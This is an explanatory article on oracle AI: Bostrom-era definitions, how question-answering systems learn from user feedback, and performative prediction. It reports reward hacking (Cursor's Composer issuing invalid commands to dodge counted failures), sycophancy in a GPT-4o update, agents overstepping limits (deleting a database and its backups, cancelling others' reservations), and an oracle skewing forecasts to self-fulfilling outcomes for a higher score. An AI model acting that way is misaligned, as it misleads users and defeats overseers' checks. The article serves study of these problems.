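# Oracle AI: a question-answering superintelligence that learns from its users, and how it could drift toward harm

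## What a question-answering superintelligence would be

An oracle AI is a hypothetical superintelligence that is intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle as a confined machine with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages.

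*Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, attributes the name to Bostrom. In the theory of computation, "oracle" already meant an imaginary black box that instantly solves some class of problems, including problems that no real computer could solve. Bostrom's oracle could, at least in principle, be a real machine, and it takes questions in ordinary language.

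### Why people wanted one

In *Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 post to a mailing list on advanced AI, Bostrom (2005) compared two goals that a designer might try to write down. One was to remake the world as humanity would want it if it knew more and had thought for longer. The other was, roughly, to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. The second goal looked much easier to specify. If designers could also rule out crude failures, such as a machine that converts the universe into computing hardware in order to answer better, they could ask the oracle for drugs to cure cancer. They could also ask it how to build a more ambitious AI safely, or what would happen under several courses of action before choosing one. People would have access to superhuman knowledge and still make the decisions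 themselves. Bostrom wrote, however, that he had no settled opinion on whether the oracle was the best option.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also argues that people would agree more about what makes an oracle safe than about what makes an autonomous AI safe. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, and those values conflict. But they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Values also take a great deal of description, so if the length of a full specification is a rough guide to difficulty, a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. The paper warns against taking that estimate too literally.

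The agreement also covers only what a safe oracle is, and leaves open who may question it. Each group would like its own oracle to answer everything and its rivals' oracles to refuse many questions. Bostrom conceded in 2005 that somebody would have to restrict the right to ask, since a terrorist could ask for the best way to destroy the world, and that whoever held the right would be very powerful. He defended the oracle on the grounds that any group that builds the first general AI raises the same worry about control, and that a group unwise enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably build a dangerous world-changing AI directly if it had no oracle.

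### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom later compared the oracle with three other types of advanced AI in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for a reading group on the book, summarises the four types. They are easiest to tell apart by asking each for the same thing, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer.

An oracle returns a document and does nothing further. The document might describe a molecule, how to make it and what effects to expect. Chemists then decide whether to synthesise the molecule, regulators decide whether to allow a trial, and patients decide whether to take part.

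A genie carries out a high-level command from its users, choosing the steps itself, and then waits for the next command. If told to produce a cure, it would order the materials, run the laboratory, test the candidate drugs and stop once it had made the cure.

A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Nobody has to ask it for a cure for pancreatic cancer. If its objectives include human health, it might work on one because that ranked high among the things it could do, then move on to the next task without returning for instructions.

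A tool computes a result and displays it. For example, a researcher chooses a criterion, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a certain protein, and the program ranks ten million molecules by it. The researcher reads the ranking and decides what to try. Tools differ from the other three types, on Grace's account, in that they are not directed at goals, though people dispute whether a very powerful tool could stay that way.

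The boundaries are loose, and an oracle could be a kind of tool or a full goal-pursuing system whose designers have restricted it to answering. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes the second view and classes oracles as genies, because answering a question is one limited task among others. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task as something a system can finish within some region of space and time and with bounded effort, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without such a stopping point.

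The four types also differ little in what they could ultimately do. Grace reports Bostrom's view that each could more or less emulate the others, since a genie can answer questions and an oracle can supply the blueprints for a genie. The types therefore differ mainly in how they are controlled. An oracle that could answer any question would not be easier to build, either. In a passage reproduced in reader's notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls fully general question-answering "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI itself. He adds that anyone who solved it could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions.

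Some oracles for narrow subjects already exist. A pocket calculator, for example, is a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. Arbital describes a more ambitious one, which would report whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. People might manage to build it safely, but according to Arbital, there is no apparent way to use it to save the world, and the restriction that makes it safe also removes most of the reasons for wanting it.

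Leaving decisions to people also has drawbacks. Grace points out that a machine that waits for human consent may be too slow to compete with machines that do not, especially if its overseers must understand every choice. And an oracle that works exactly as intended will still serve whoever uses it. Partly for that reason, Bostrom did not think it was obvious how the four types rank in safety.

### Predictors, question-answerers and advisers

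Oracles also differ in the kinds of question they answer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, drew on an old draft by Daniel Dewey to distinguish three kinds of system that only supply information. A predictor takes in data and returns probabilities for data not yet seen. A question-answerer gathers data about the world and answers a particular question. An adviser answers questions of the form "what ought we to do?"

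A doctor treating a cancer patient could ask a predictor how likely similar patients are to survive five years if they receive a certain drug. She could ask a question-answerer which mutation drives the tumour, or an adviser which treatment to give. The last question has no answer until somebody decides how to weigh extra months of life against pain, expense and the risk of an early death.

The difference between predicting and advising can be stated precisely in decision theory. P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y if the doctor takes action a, and U(y) is how good outcome y is. A predictor only has to supply P(y | a). An adviser has to find the action a that maximises the sum of P(y | a) × U(y) over all outcomes, which requires U as well. Evidence about tumours can keep improving P without determining U. An adviser whose U is wrong, or covers survival but omits pain, can therefore recommend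 the wrong treatment even if its medical predictions are accurate.

The doctor could write down a usable U for one patient. An adviser to governments on open-ended questions would need a U that covered almost everything people care about. pedrochaves and colleagues therefore describe the adviser as "FAI-complete", meaning as hard to build safely as a Friendly AI, the older term for a superintelligence that shares human values. On that view, a team able to build a safe adviser could skip it and build the Friendly AI directly.

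The question-answerer falls awkwardly between the other two. "Which mutation drives this tumour?" is a question of fact. "What is the best treatment?" has the same grammar, but the answer depends on a whole U that defines "best". A request for "a cure" also depends on one, because it implies that the patient should survive, keep her memory and not infect her neighbours. Many useful questions are phrased this loosely, and designers would have to stop the question-answerer from becoming an adviser whenever it received one.

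The predictor seems to avoid these problems, since a probability can be right or wrong regardless of what anyone values. It is the kind of oracle that most plausibly needs no view of what is good, and several later safety proposals start from it. But pedrochaves and colleagues list two proposed dangers: a predictor might come to behave as though it had goals, and its predictions might influence the people who read them.

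### Models, training and goals

Definitions of this sort describe an oracle's outward behavior. The early literature deliberately stayed general about how an oracle would come to behave that way, and the companion paper leaves open which technical approach might produce a general AI. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so understanding the rest of the subject requires a little of that field's vocabulary.

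A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, performs a calculation determined by the parameters, and outputs text or a probability. Training sets the parameters by running the model on many examples and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch, so that outputs with better scores become more likely. The training signal is the number or comparison used to judge which outputs were better.

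A predictor can learn by assigning probabilities to the next word of a document and being scored on how much probability it gave to the actual next word. Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to supply the correct answer. The model produces an output and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more common. Designers can therefore use it to train an oracle on questions whose answers they do not know, but whatever produces the reward determines what the oracle learns.

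Here, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing outputs for the effects they will have. A thermometer is not an agent, but a program that trades shares to increase a balance is one to a small degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that every true oracle would be an agent. He reasoned that there are vastly more wrong beliefs than right ones, so a machine that reliably arrives at the right ones must be searching for them. More hardware would help it find them, which would give it a reason to acquire hardware. The claim that such a machine must search is hard to deny. But the conclusion about hardware also assumes that a process which searches over possible beliefs will search over ways to change the world, and much of the later disagreement about oracles is about whether that assumption holds.

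Finally, what a system comes to pursue, if anything, can differ from what its designers train it on. Suppose that experts mark an oracle's answers and training rewards the ones they mark correct. The model could learn to report what is true, or it could learn to report what the experts believe. Both policies earn the same rewards when the experts are right, so training cannot distinguish them there. They differ only on questions where the experts are mistaken, which are the questions people wanted a superintelligence to answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that teaching an AI to be safe by reinforcement learning is much easier than writing a formal goal with the same result, but that it is much easier to check whether an AI is following a formal goal.

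### How today's chat assistants compare

A chat assistant looks much like an early oracle. A person types a question, the assistant replies with text, and the person decides what to do about it. The underlying model is a predictor, because developers first train it to continue enormous quantities of text.

Developers then train the model on approval. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers, and training shifts the assistant towards the kind they prefer. Developers also train it on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. The oracle in the early papers answers one question at a time, but an assistant holds conversations, so each reply affects what the user asks next. Developers also increasingly connect assistants to software that lets them do more than answer, such as search the web, run programs, edit files and send messages.

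An oracle that can also carry out tasks has become what Bostrom calls a genie. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) makes the same comparison. It describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Both agents completed their tasks. An oracle asked about the gym class could at worst have explained how to cancel a stranger's reservation, and a person would have had to do it.

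### An answer is also an act

An oracle's main safeguard is the person between it and the world, but this safeguard is weaker than it looks. Michael Wilson, in the message Bostrom was answering in 2005, argued that asking an oracle for a plan of action allows it to optimise reality with you as the intermediary. If a million patients take a drug because an oracle recommended it, the oracle has changed a million lives without taking any physical action itself. The definition allows for this with a large exception, "except by answering questions". People want an oracle because its answers will have effects, since a cure is useful only if someone uses it. Yet they also want it to choose each answer for its truth, regardless of the effects. Some answers also affect whether they turn out to be true, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one.

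Human judgement catches only part of this. Grace considers a genie that describes its plan before acting, and her point also applies to any oracle that describes the results of a proposal. A short description can't include everything that would happen, so the system must choose what to mention. If it is wrong about what people value, it may leave out details that would have made them refuse.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed the methods of control then available and concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remains potentially dangerous. The companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, mainly because a machine without manipulators has fewer ways to do harm. That holds if everything else stays equal, but people who believe a machine is safe may consult it more often and check it less. The same paper lists simple dependence on the oracle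 among the dangers. Both conclusions rest on argument alone, because in 2012 there was nothing resembling a general oracle to test.

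## How such a system could learn from its users

A user sends an oracle a photograph of a dark spot on her arm and asks, "Should I see a doctor about this mole?" To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the oracle has only two replies. It can refer her by telling her to book an appointment, or reassure her by telling her that the mole looks harmless. Training can make either reply more common, depending on what the developers record and how they turn the record into a training signal. They can use five main kinds of record, and in four of them the reply can influence the number later used to judge it.

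### A fixed body of text and data

The first kind is a collection that existed before she asked. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public webpages, forums and blogs among the training material. Such a collection might include dermatology textbooks, threads where strangers reply to people worried about a mole, and a hospital's photographs of moles with the laboratory result for each. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the next word or laboratory result that actually appears in the collection. The oracle becomes more likely to reply as people have replied to similar questions, or to give the probability of cancer that the hospital's data support.

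The reply's effect on this user cannot change the score, because the textbook and the laboratory results stay the same whatever she does next. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a safety measure, using only this kind of signal.

But a collection is fixed only for one round of training. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's crawler gathered webpages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and earlier models, including GPT-5.6, generated some of the training data. If a user pasted a chatbot's advice about moles into a public forum in 2025, that advice could have helped train a model released in 2026. This route is slow, and each answer makes up a tiny part of the training data.

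### Answers joined to later outcomes

Developers could also keep a log that joins each question and reply to what happened afterwards, such as the result of a biopsy. Suppose the oracle states a probability q that the mole is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Let y be 1 if the biopsy finds melanoma and 0 if it does not. One common way to score the forecast is:

S(q, y) = 1 − (y − q)²

A forecast of 100% that turns out right scores 1, and a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong scores 0. Now let p be the true chance of melanoma among users whose moles look like this one. The expected score, E[S], is the average score over many such users:

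E[S] = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q, and it lowers the score unless q equals p. If p is 10%, an oracle that reports 10% scores 0.910 on average, one that reports 2% scores 0.904, and one that reports 50% scores 0.750. Training on this score therefore makes accurate probabilities more likely. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

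The algebra treats p as fixed, which is reasonable if the outcome is whether the mole was already cancerous when she asked. But if the outcome is whether she is alive in five years, a reply that sends her to a surgeon changes p. The reply also affects whether anybody learns the outcome, which is a problem even when p is fixed.

### The missing-outcome problem

The log records only what happened after the reply the oracle gave. If the oracle refers a user to a doctor and a surgeon removes an early melanoma, nobody observes what would have happened if the oracle had reassured her instead. If it reassures her and she stays at home, there may be no outcome to record.

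Suppose 10,000 users ask about moles. Of these, 2,000 describe a mole that has changed shape or colour, and 8,000 describe one that has not. The oracle refers a random 90% of the first group and a random 10% of the second to a doctor. Everyone it refers sees the doctor and gets a correct diagnosis, and nobody else does.

| Mole | Users | With melanoma | Referred | Melanomas diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
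| Changed | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 1,800 | 180 |
| Unchanged | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 800 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) | 2,600 | 188 |

The log contains 2,600 diagnoses, of which 188, or 7.2%, are melanoma. A developer who took that as the rate among everyone who asks would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.5, because the oracle mostly referred people whose moles looked bad. The log also omits the 92 people with melanoma whom the oracle reassured.

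Developers can correct the estimate if they know how likely the oracle was to refer each person. They count each referred user as standing for several similar users, with a weight of one divided by her probability of referral:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ / e(xᵢ) over all referred users

Here N is the number of people who asked, yᵢ is 1 if user i turned out to have melanoma and 0 if not, xᵢ is her description of the mole, and e(xᵢ) is the probability that the oracle refers someone who gives that description. The 180 melanomas among changed moles count as 180 / 0.9 = 200, and the 8 among unchanged moles count as 8 / 0.1 = 80. The total is 280 out of 10,000, or 2.8%, which is correct.

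The correction needs every kind of user to have a reasonable chance of referral. If the oracle never refers people with unchanged moles, e(x) is zero for them and the log contains nothing to reweight. If it refers one in a thousand, eight of them see a doctor and each is counted as a thousand people. The chance that none of the eight has melanoma is 92%, and the estimate for the whole group is then zero. If one of them does have it, the estimate is 1,000 melanomas in a group that has 80. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but it would be useless to a developer with one log.

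It also requires the developers to know why an outcome is in the log. They know how likely the oracle was to refer a user, but not how likely each user was to act on the referral. Suppose only 400 of the 800 referred users with unchanged moles go to a doctor. Seven of the eight users with melanoma are among them because their moles itch, which they never told the oracle. The log then shows a melanoma rate of 1.75% in a group whose true rate is 1%, and weighting by the oracle's referral probabilities does not remove the error.

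Reweighting works in the example because the referred users can represent the reassured ones, and the reply did not change whether a mole was already melanoma when the user asked. But the reply can affect survival, so developers can infer little about the survival of people who stayed at home from that of people who saw a doctor. The log has no survival data for those who stayed at home. Developers could get some from a cancer registry, or by contacting a random sample of reassured users a year later. They could then compare the average effects of the two replies, although they still would not know how the other reply would have affected any one user.

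The randomness can also harm users. In the example, the oracle reassures 200 people whose moles have changed, and 20 of them have melanoma. An oracle that referred all 2,000 would serve those people better but learn nothing about how reassurance affects them.

### Ratings and comparisons

Few users will report a biopsy result, but many will press a button. Developers can record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or show the user two replies and ask which she prefers. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns such comparisons into a reward:

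P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

The left side is the probability that a user who asked question x prefers reply a to reply b. The reward r(x, a) measures how much users like reply a to that question, and exp is the exponential function. If two replies have equal rewards, users choose each half the time. If the reward for reassurance is 1 higher than for referral, they choose reassurance 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change it.

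Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate it. They adjust this model until the formula gives high probability to the choices users made. The reward model can then rate millions of replies that no user has seen. But it gives each reply a single score for all users, so it averages the preferences of a user who wants blunt advice with those of a user who wants comfort.

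The oracle is then trained by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as:

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β × E[KL(π, π₀)]

Developers train the oracle to increase J(π). Here π is the oracle during training, which gives reply a to question x with probability π(a | x), and π₀ is the starting model. The first E is an average over questions and over the replies that π gives to them. KL(π, π₀) measures how much the two models differ on a question. It is the sum, over all possible replies, of π(a | x) × log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)], and it is zero when the models behave identically. The second E averages it over questions. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on this difference. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from replies like those of the starting model, so its ratings of very different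 replies may be meaningless.

If training finds the best possible π, each reply's probability is proportional to π₀(a | x) × exp(r(x, a) / β). Suppose the starting model refers the user 80% of the time and reassures her 20% of the time, and users prefer reassurance by the 73% margin above. Reassurance then rises from 20% to 40% if β is 1, and to 93% if β is 0.25. Neither formula includes the biopsy result. The user rated the reply within a minute of reading it, and a person with melanoma may have been as pleased to be reassured as anyone else. The reply therefore directly affects the rating by changing how she feels.

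Deployed assistants learn from ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model. It later concluded that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

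### Signs of use

The system can learn from a user's behavior even if she never presses a feedback button. She may ask a follow-up question, rephrase her question in irritation, close the window, or come back the next day. Developers can turn any of these actions into a reward, for example 1 if she returns within a week and 0 if she does not. Training then makes replies that precede a return visit more likely. Data on this behavior is plentiful but ambiguous. A user may return because the first answer helped, or because it left her anxious. If the oracle refers her to a doctor who settles the matter, she may have no reason to come back.

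The most detailed public accounts of training on such traces come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), so training teaches the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

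The update itself follows a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward it receives, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Each update makes suggestions similar to the rewarded ones more likely in similar code, and those similar to the penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the version of the model being updated. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to its users and collect their reactions before the next update, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step when Jain wrote. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

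Acceptance can be a poor guide to usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for how many of the accepted characters programmers kept in their code. This measure is closer to a later outcome than to a sign of use, and coding assistants can track it easily because, unlike a biopsy result, it appears in the same software as the answer.

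Cursor later applied live training to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two occasions on which the model learned to exploit gaps in how it was scored. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. It would have made far fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

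Both cases are versions of the missing-outcome problem in which the model's own behaviour determines what gets recorded. The same could happen with an oracle that assesses moles. Suppose it earns 0.75 for a referral that finds melanoma, −0.25 for one that does not, and 0 when no diagnosis comes back. A changed mole has a 10% chance of being melanoma, so a referral earns 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15 on average, while reassurance earns 0 because no diagnosis comes back. Training would push the oracle to reassure everyone, including the 200 people with changed moles who have melanoma. Cursor could count broken commands as failures because each one left a record, but an undiagnosed melanoma leaves no record, at least for some time.

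Observing users for longer would catch some of these errors. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A user who is reassured in January and diagnosed in March will presumably be dissatisfied by April. But measuring satisfaction over months also rewards a reply's other effects on her, such as making her more dependent on the assistant.

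### Choosing between released versions

Developers also learn from users when they decide which version of a system to keep. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to two versions, average some measure for each group, and release the version with the better average. Suppose version A refers 30% of people who ask about moles to a doctor, and 40% of its users return within a month. For version B, the figures are 20% and 42%. If the developers choose by return visits, they release version B, and reassurance becomes more common even though nobody read any replies about moles.

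Choosing between versions this way keeps all of the winner's habits, including those unrelated to the measure. A test covers every subject that users raise, so the difference in return visits may have come from conversations about homework or recipes. A choice between two versions also supplies at most one bit of information, whereas reinforcement learning uses millions of separate replies. But random assignment partly solves the missing-outcome problem, because it shows what happens on average to similar people under each version, provided that someone records the outcome. Since the measure can cover weeks of use, selection can also favour effects that no reward for a single reply would pick up, which is why some writers treat it as a possible source of long-term goals. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude it from their proposed training process, along with direct training on users' reactions.

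OpenAI and Cursor both use such tests. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the April 2025 model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues tested a live-trained Composer and found that 2.28% more of its edits remained in users' code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

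### What the questions reveal by themselves

Even without ratings or outcomes, the system could learn a great deal about its users from their questions. A sudden rise in questions about moles from one city suggests that something there has frightened people, perhaps a local death or a television programme. Questions can also reveal people's circumstances and plans. Somebody who asks whether she can have a mole removed while pregnant has revealed that she is pregnant, and somebody who asks how soon a new employer's health insurance would cover a biopsy may be about to change jobs. The system could also learn what people believe from what they assume in their questions. Somebody who asks "Which sunscreens don't cause melanoma?" assumes that some of them do.

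An oracle could learn these patterns the way it learns from a textbook, by predicting the next word of users' messages. It would then have a more detailed picture than any survey could provide of what people fear, intend and believe, broken down by place, date and turn of phrase. The picture would be skewed, because people ask about what worries or confuses them and seldom about what they consider settled. The oracle's answers would also affect the picture, because if it tells users that uneven edges are a warning sign, more of them will ask about uneven edges.

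Developers can combine users' questions with other records. Google (2026) says its Gemini apps collect interaction logs and, from users of the mobile app, data such as contacts, installed apps and screen content. The questions have also become more intimate. OpenAI observed in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier. Knowing what a user fears helps an oracle explain things to her, and would help it just as much to persuade her if training rewarded that.

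### What developers disclose about current practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use a standard form to state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it, and whether they used data from their other products. The answers from 2026 show that learning from users is normal.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answers no to the first question and yes to the second. It names ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and adds that users can opt out. Anthropic answers yes to both questions for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). It limits the data to chats and coding sessions that users submitted as feedback or otherwise allowed it to use, and also mentions employees' use of internal versions. Both companies completed their forms by release day, when the public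 could hardly have used the finished models, so their different answers to the first question may reflect different readings of it. In its October 2026 model reports, Anthropic (2026) also lists user data among the sources for its newer Claude 5.5 models.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with the Gemini apps as training data, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists users' interactions with the model. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that its model Muse Spark was also trained on data from users' interactions. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) had announced that the company would train on the questions people in the EU ask its assistant. Business customers often have different terms. For example, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises not to train on their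 data by default.

These documents establish that user data goes into training, but they give little detail about how developers train on it. A chat can serve as text to predict, as a source of questions for reinforcement learning, or as a rated example. Anthropic and Google mention preference data without saying how much of it came from users and how much from paid raters. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an independent assessment, found 80 such summaries and failed to find 46 others that it considered mandatory. It gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark a D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

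None of these companies describes linking health advice, or similar advice, to what later happened to the user. The closest practice they describe is measuring the code that programmers keep. Continuous training on users' live reactions also appears unusual. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other developers trained on static datasets or ratings from paid raters and released a new model every few months. By March 2026, Cursor could release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours.

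For the question about the mole, the five signals compare as follows.

| Signal | What developers record | What they compute | What becomes more likely | Can the reply affect the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text and data | Textbooks, forum threads, photographs with laboratory results | Probability given to the actual next word or result | Replies that match the collection | No, except through later collections |
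| Outcomes | Question, reply and biopsy result | Score of the forecast against the result | Accurate probabilities, where results come back | Yes, by changing the outcome or whether anyone records it |
| Ratings and comparisons | Thumbs up or down, or the preferred reply of two | Reward from the Bradley-Terry model | Replies that users like on reading them | Yes, through the user's feelings and beliefs |
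| Signs of use | Follow-up questions, complaints, return visits | Reward for each chosen sign | Replies that precede those signs | Yes, through the user's later behaviour |
| Choice between versions | Average ratings or use for each version | Difference between the averages | Every habit of the winning version | Yes, through weeks of effects on many users |

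## When an answer changes the outcome it predicts

People act on forecasts, and their actions can change the event being forecast. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank is about to fail, depositors will withdraw their money, and the bank may fail for that reason alone. An oracle trained by scoring its forecasts against later events can therefore influence its own score, even though the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

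### The old problem of public forecasts

Economists and sociologists argued about forecasts that change their own outcomes decades before anyone proposed an oracle AI. Some of these forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p that a bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, and drivers' responses make the actual probability 0.9 − 0.8p. If the service announces 90%, most drivers stay away and the probability falls to 18%. If it announces 18%, they come back and the probability rises to 76%. As Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which comes true because people believe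 it.

The traffic service can give one accurate forecast. If it announces a 50% chance of a jam, the chance is 50%. A forecast that is still accurate after people have heard it and acted on it is called a fixed point. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in another paper, used a theorem from topology to prove that fixed points exist under fairly general conditions.

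Suppose there are only two outcomes: the event happens or it doesn't. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line y = p and ends on or below it. If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the response jump, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and every point where it does is a fixed point.

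But responses can jump. If every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and uses it otherwise, no single number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 proofs also gave no practical method for finding a fixed point. Perdomo gives a practical method that works even when responses jump, by letting the forecaster randomise. Suppose a service announced a 49% chance of a jam on half of all days and 51% on the rest. Jams would occur on half of all days, so the forecasts would pass any test too coarse to distinguish 49% from 51%.

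Whether forecasts mostly fulfil or mostly defeat themselves depends on the subject. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely an influential oracle's market predictions are to negate themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and called predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they predict. In one of its examples, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

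### Where the proof of honesty fails

The proper scoring rule from the mole example shows what the guarantee of honesty depends on. Statisticians call the same rule on a different scale, 1 − 2(y − p)², the quadratic score. Here p is the probability that the oracle announces, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is:

E[S] = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

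The middle term penalizes uncertainty, and it is largest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. The last term penalizes inaccuracy. As long as q is fixed, the oracle can change only the last term.

John McCarthy openly stated the assumption that forecasters cannot influence the event in an early paper on scoring rules in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and most later work on the subject has kept it. If people react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the expected score becomes:

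E[S] = 1 − 2f(p)[1 − f(p)] − 2[p − f(p)]²

The oracle now has two ways to raise its score. It can move the forecast closer to the truth, or it can choose a forecast that makes the event easier to predict. The slope of the expected score separates the two:

dE[S]/dp = 4[f(p) − p] + f′(p)(4p − 2)

Here f′(p) is the rate at which the event's probability rises as the announced probability rises. The first term rewards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second term rewards influence, and at a fixed point it is zero only if f′(p) is zero or p is one half. Otherwise the oracle can raise its score by moving away from the honest answer.

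### An oracle that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces p, a run occurs with probability:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

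The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. One such bank in ten suffers a run after a forecast of 10%, and nine in ten do after a forecast of 90%. Both forecasts are honest because each matches what the oracle expects to happen after making it. The paper gives the function and its fixed points, and the figures below come from applying the quadratic score to them.

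| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An oracle that maximises its expected score announces that a run is certain, because no other forecast scores higher. A run then follows 94.6% of the time. Since some banks survive, the forecast is slightly wrong, which lowers the oracle's score by 0.006 compared with the honest forecast of 90%. But the announcement also makes runs more predictable, which raises its score by 0.078. A forecast of 10% would have been exactly right and left nine banks in ten safe, but it would have scored lower.

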